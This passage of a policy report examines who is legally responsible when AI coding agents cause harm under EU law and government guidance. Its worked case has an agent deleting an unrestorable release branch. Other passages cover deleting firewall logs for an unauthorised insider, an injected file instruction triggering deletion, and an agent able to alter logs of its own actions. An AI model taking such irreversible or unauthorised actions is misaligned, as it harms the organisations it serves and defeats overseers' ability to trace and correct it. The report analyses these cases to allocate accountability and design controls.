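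Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can become a provider by, for example, substantially changing a high-risk system or using an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose. If the team's company set its coding agent to rank job applicants, the company would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to hand over documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

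Companies that supply models, tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help they will give. The July amendments added AI models to that list by name and made breaches punishable by fines. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. A single agent might run in one vendor's sandbox, send its calls to another vendor's policy engine and depend on a server rule that the customer wrote.

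The Act doesn't specify which layer should hold safety rules, but the technical standards under it may favour limiting an agent's permissions. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

A coding agent that customers install also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products. Since 11 September 2026, its maker has had 24 hours to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The full product requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. The law directly affects the harness, though an agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside it.

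### Product liability for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving negligence. Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Components can be intangible, so a model can be a component of an agent.

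If a defective model makes an agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent's manufacturer or the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design, so a court may have to decide whether the model or the harness should have prevented the harm. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that their later updates introduce, and they can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. A court can reduce the compensation if that person was partly at fault, so a user who approved a dangerous command could receive less.

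The directive protects people, not companies. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not property used only for professional purposes or any data used professionally. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent whose outdated data costs a client money. The directive's recitals exclude purely financial losses, so that client would probably need a different legal basis. Nannini and colleagues also say that breaking the AI Act's accuracy rules would be strong evidence of a defect. That claim is better supported, because courts must presume a product defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question.

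### Government advice on agents

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom put most weight on permissions and identity. They say an organisation should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and should not be able to change its own privileges. The agencies also address the model itself, advising developers to train agents in simulated environments where the agents can learn the consequences of their actions without doing damage.

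One of their scenarios closely resembles the branch deletion. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Microsoft's rule that an agent never has more authority than the person asking would have prevented this.

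The agencies also warn that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs can make it hard to work out which component caused an error. They advise organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

NIST has also concentrated on identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify software agents, authorise them to act for someone and track what they do. That work supports the credential layer. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, focuses more on the deploying organisation. Like the NIST paper, it is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy in advance, make specific people accountable, add technical controls and help users use the agent responsibly.

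### What suppliers ask of their customers

Anthropic tells customers that its safeguards are no guarantee, and encourages them to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. It says agent security depends on "choices made by every party involved". This is guidance, not a contract term, but it divides the work much as cloud companies do under what they call shared responsibility, where the supplier secures the service and the customer configures it safely.

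Anthropic doesn't think every customer can make every choice, so in a product like Cowork it wants administrators, rather than users, to set the limits. This gives administrators more to judge. For example, when Anthropic moved local tool servers (programs that connect Claude to other software) out of Cowork's virtual machine, it left administrators to decide which servers to allow, as they would with any other software.

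Contracts usually determine who pays for a business loss. Suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. A customer with such a contract bears most of the cost of a large accident, even if the failure was in the supplier's layer.

### Control without the means to judge

The case for sharing responsibility is that each party should answer for what it controls. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. These principles fit much of the branch case. Only the developer can retrain the model, and only the harness maker can repair a faulty check in its product. The team, unlike either of them, knows that a branch last touched two years ago still runs the company's payroll, and it can protect that branch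 on the server.

But a person can control a setting without being able to judge the risk. The programmer controls the approval button, yet the hired testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Many of the harness safeguards that Zhu and colleagues examined work only if the user turns them on. A small firm may not know they exist, and it knows far less than the supplier about how often each one fails. The exception in Article 25 could make this worse, because a provider can avoid having to help a customer by ruling out high-risk uses in advance.

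This criticism is convincing for approval prompts and default settings, where the supplier designs the choice and has the data on how people handle it. It is weaker for credentials, because a team can understand the decision to give an agent an administrator's login without knowing anything about language models.

The AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but coding agents usually don't fall into that category. For other systems, companies only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and since July 2026 the Act has stated that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

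### Who answers for the deleted branches

Suppose a software company in the EU starts using a new coding agent in January 2027. A programmer asks it to "clean up old branches", and it deletes a release branch that nobody can restore.

| Party | What it controlled | What it might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether the model tends to ask first | Failing to tell the harness maker about the model's limitations |
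| Harness maker | The checks before a command runs, and their defaults | Breaking its contract with the company |
| Code host | The deletion rules it offers | Very little, if the server applied the rules as the company set them |
| The company | The agent's credential, the server's rules and the backups | Its own loss, and any promises to its customers |
| Programmer | The wording of the request and any approval | The employer's internal rules |

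The AI Act's high-risk duties wouldn't apply, even after December 2027, because tidying a code repository isn't a high-risk use. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help either, since the claimant is a company and the lost data was used for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on its contract and on national law.

The company would have a hard time proving a breach unless the harness maker had promised that the agent wouldn't delete a release branch. A supplier that publishes its error rates, as Anthropic does for auto mode, can reply that it warned its customers. The company would then have to explain why it gave the agent a credential that allowed the deletion. If a hidden instruction in a file had caused the deletion, the attacker would be liable too, but the company would have to find the attacker first.

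Responsibility would shift if the facts were different. If the branch held the only copy of customers' personal data, the company would answer for the loss under data protection law. Nannini and colleagues cite a February 2026 warning from the Dutch data protection authority that organisations stay fully accountable for the autonomous agents they deploy. If the user were a hobbyist and the agent had deleted the only copy of family photographs, the Product Liability Directive could apply. The hobbyist could claim from the harness maker, and perhaps from the model developer, but would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the photographs could have been restored from a backup for free, the claim would probably fail, because the hobbyist would have lost nothing.

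The company would also need evidence of what happened. If the agent used the programmer's login, the server's log would show only that the programmer's account deleted the branch. The only record that the agent chose the command might be in the harness, on a machine where the agent could change files. The agent's part in the deletion would be much easier to prove if the agent had its own login and couldn't alter the logs.
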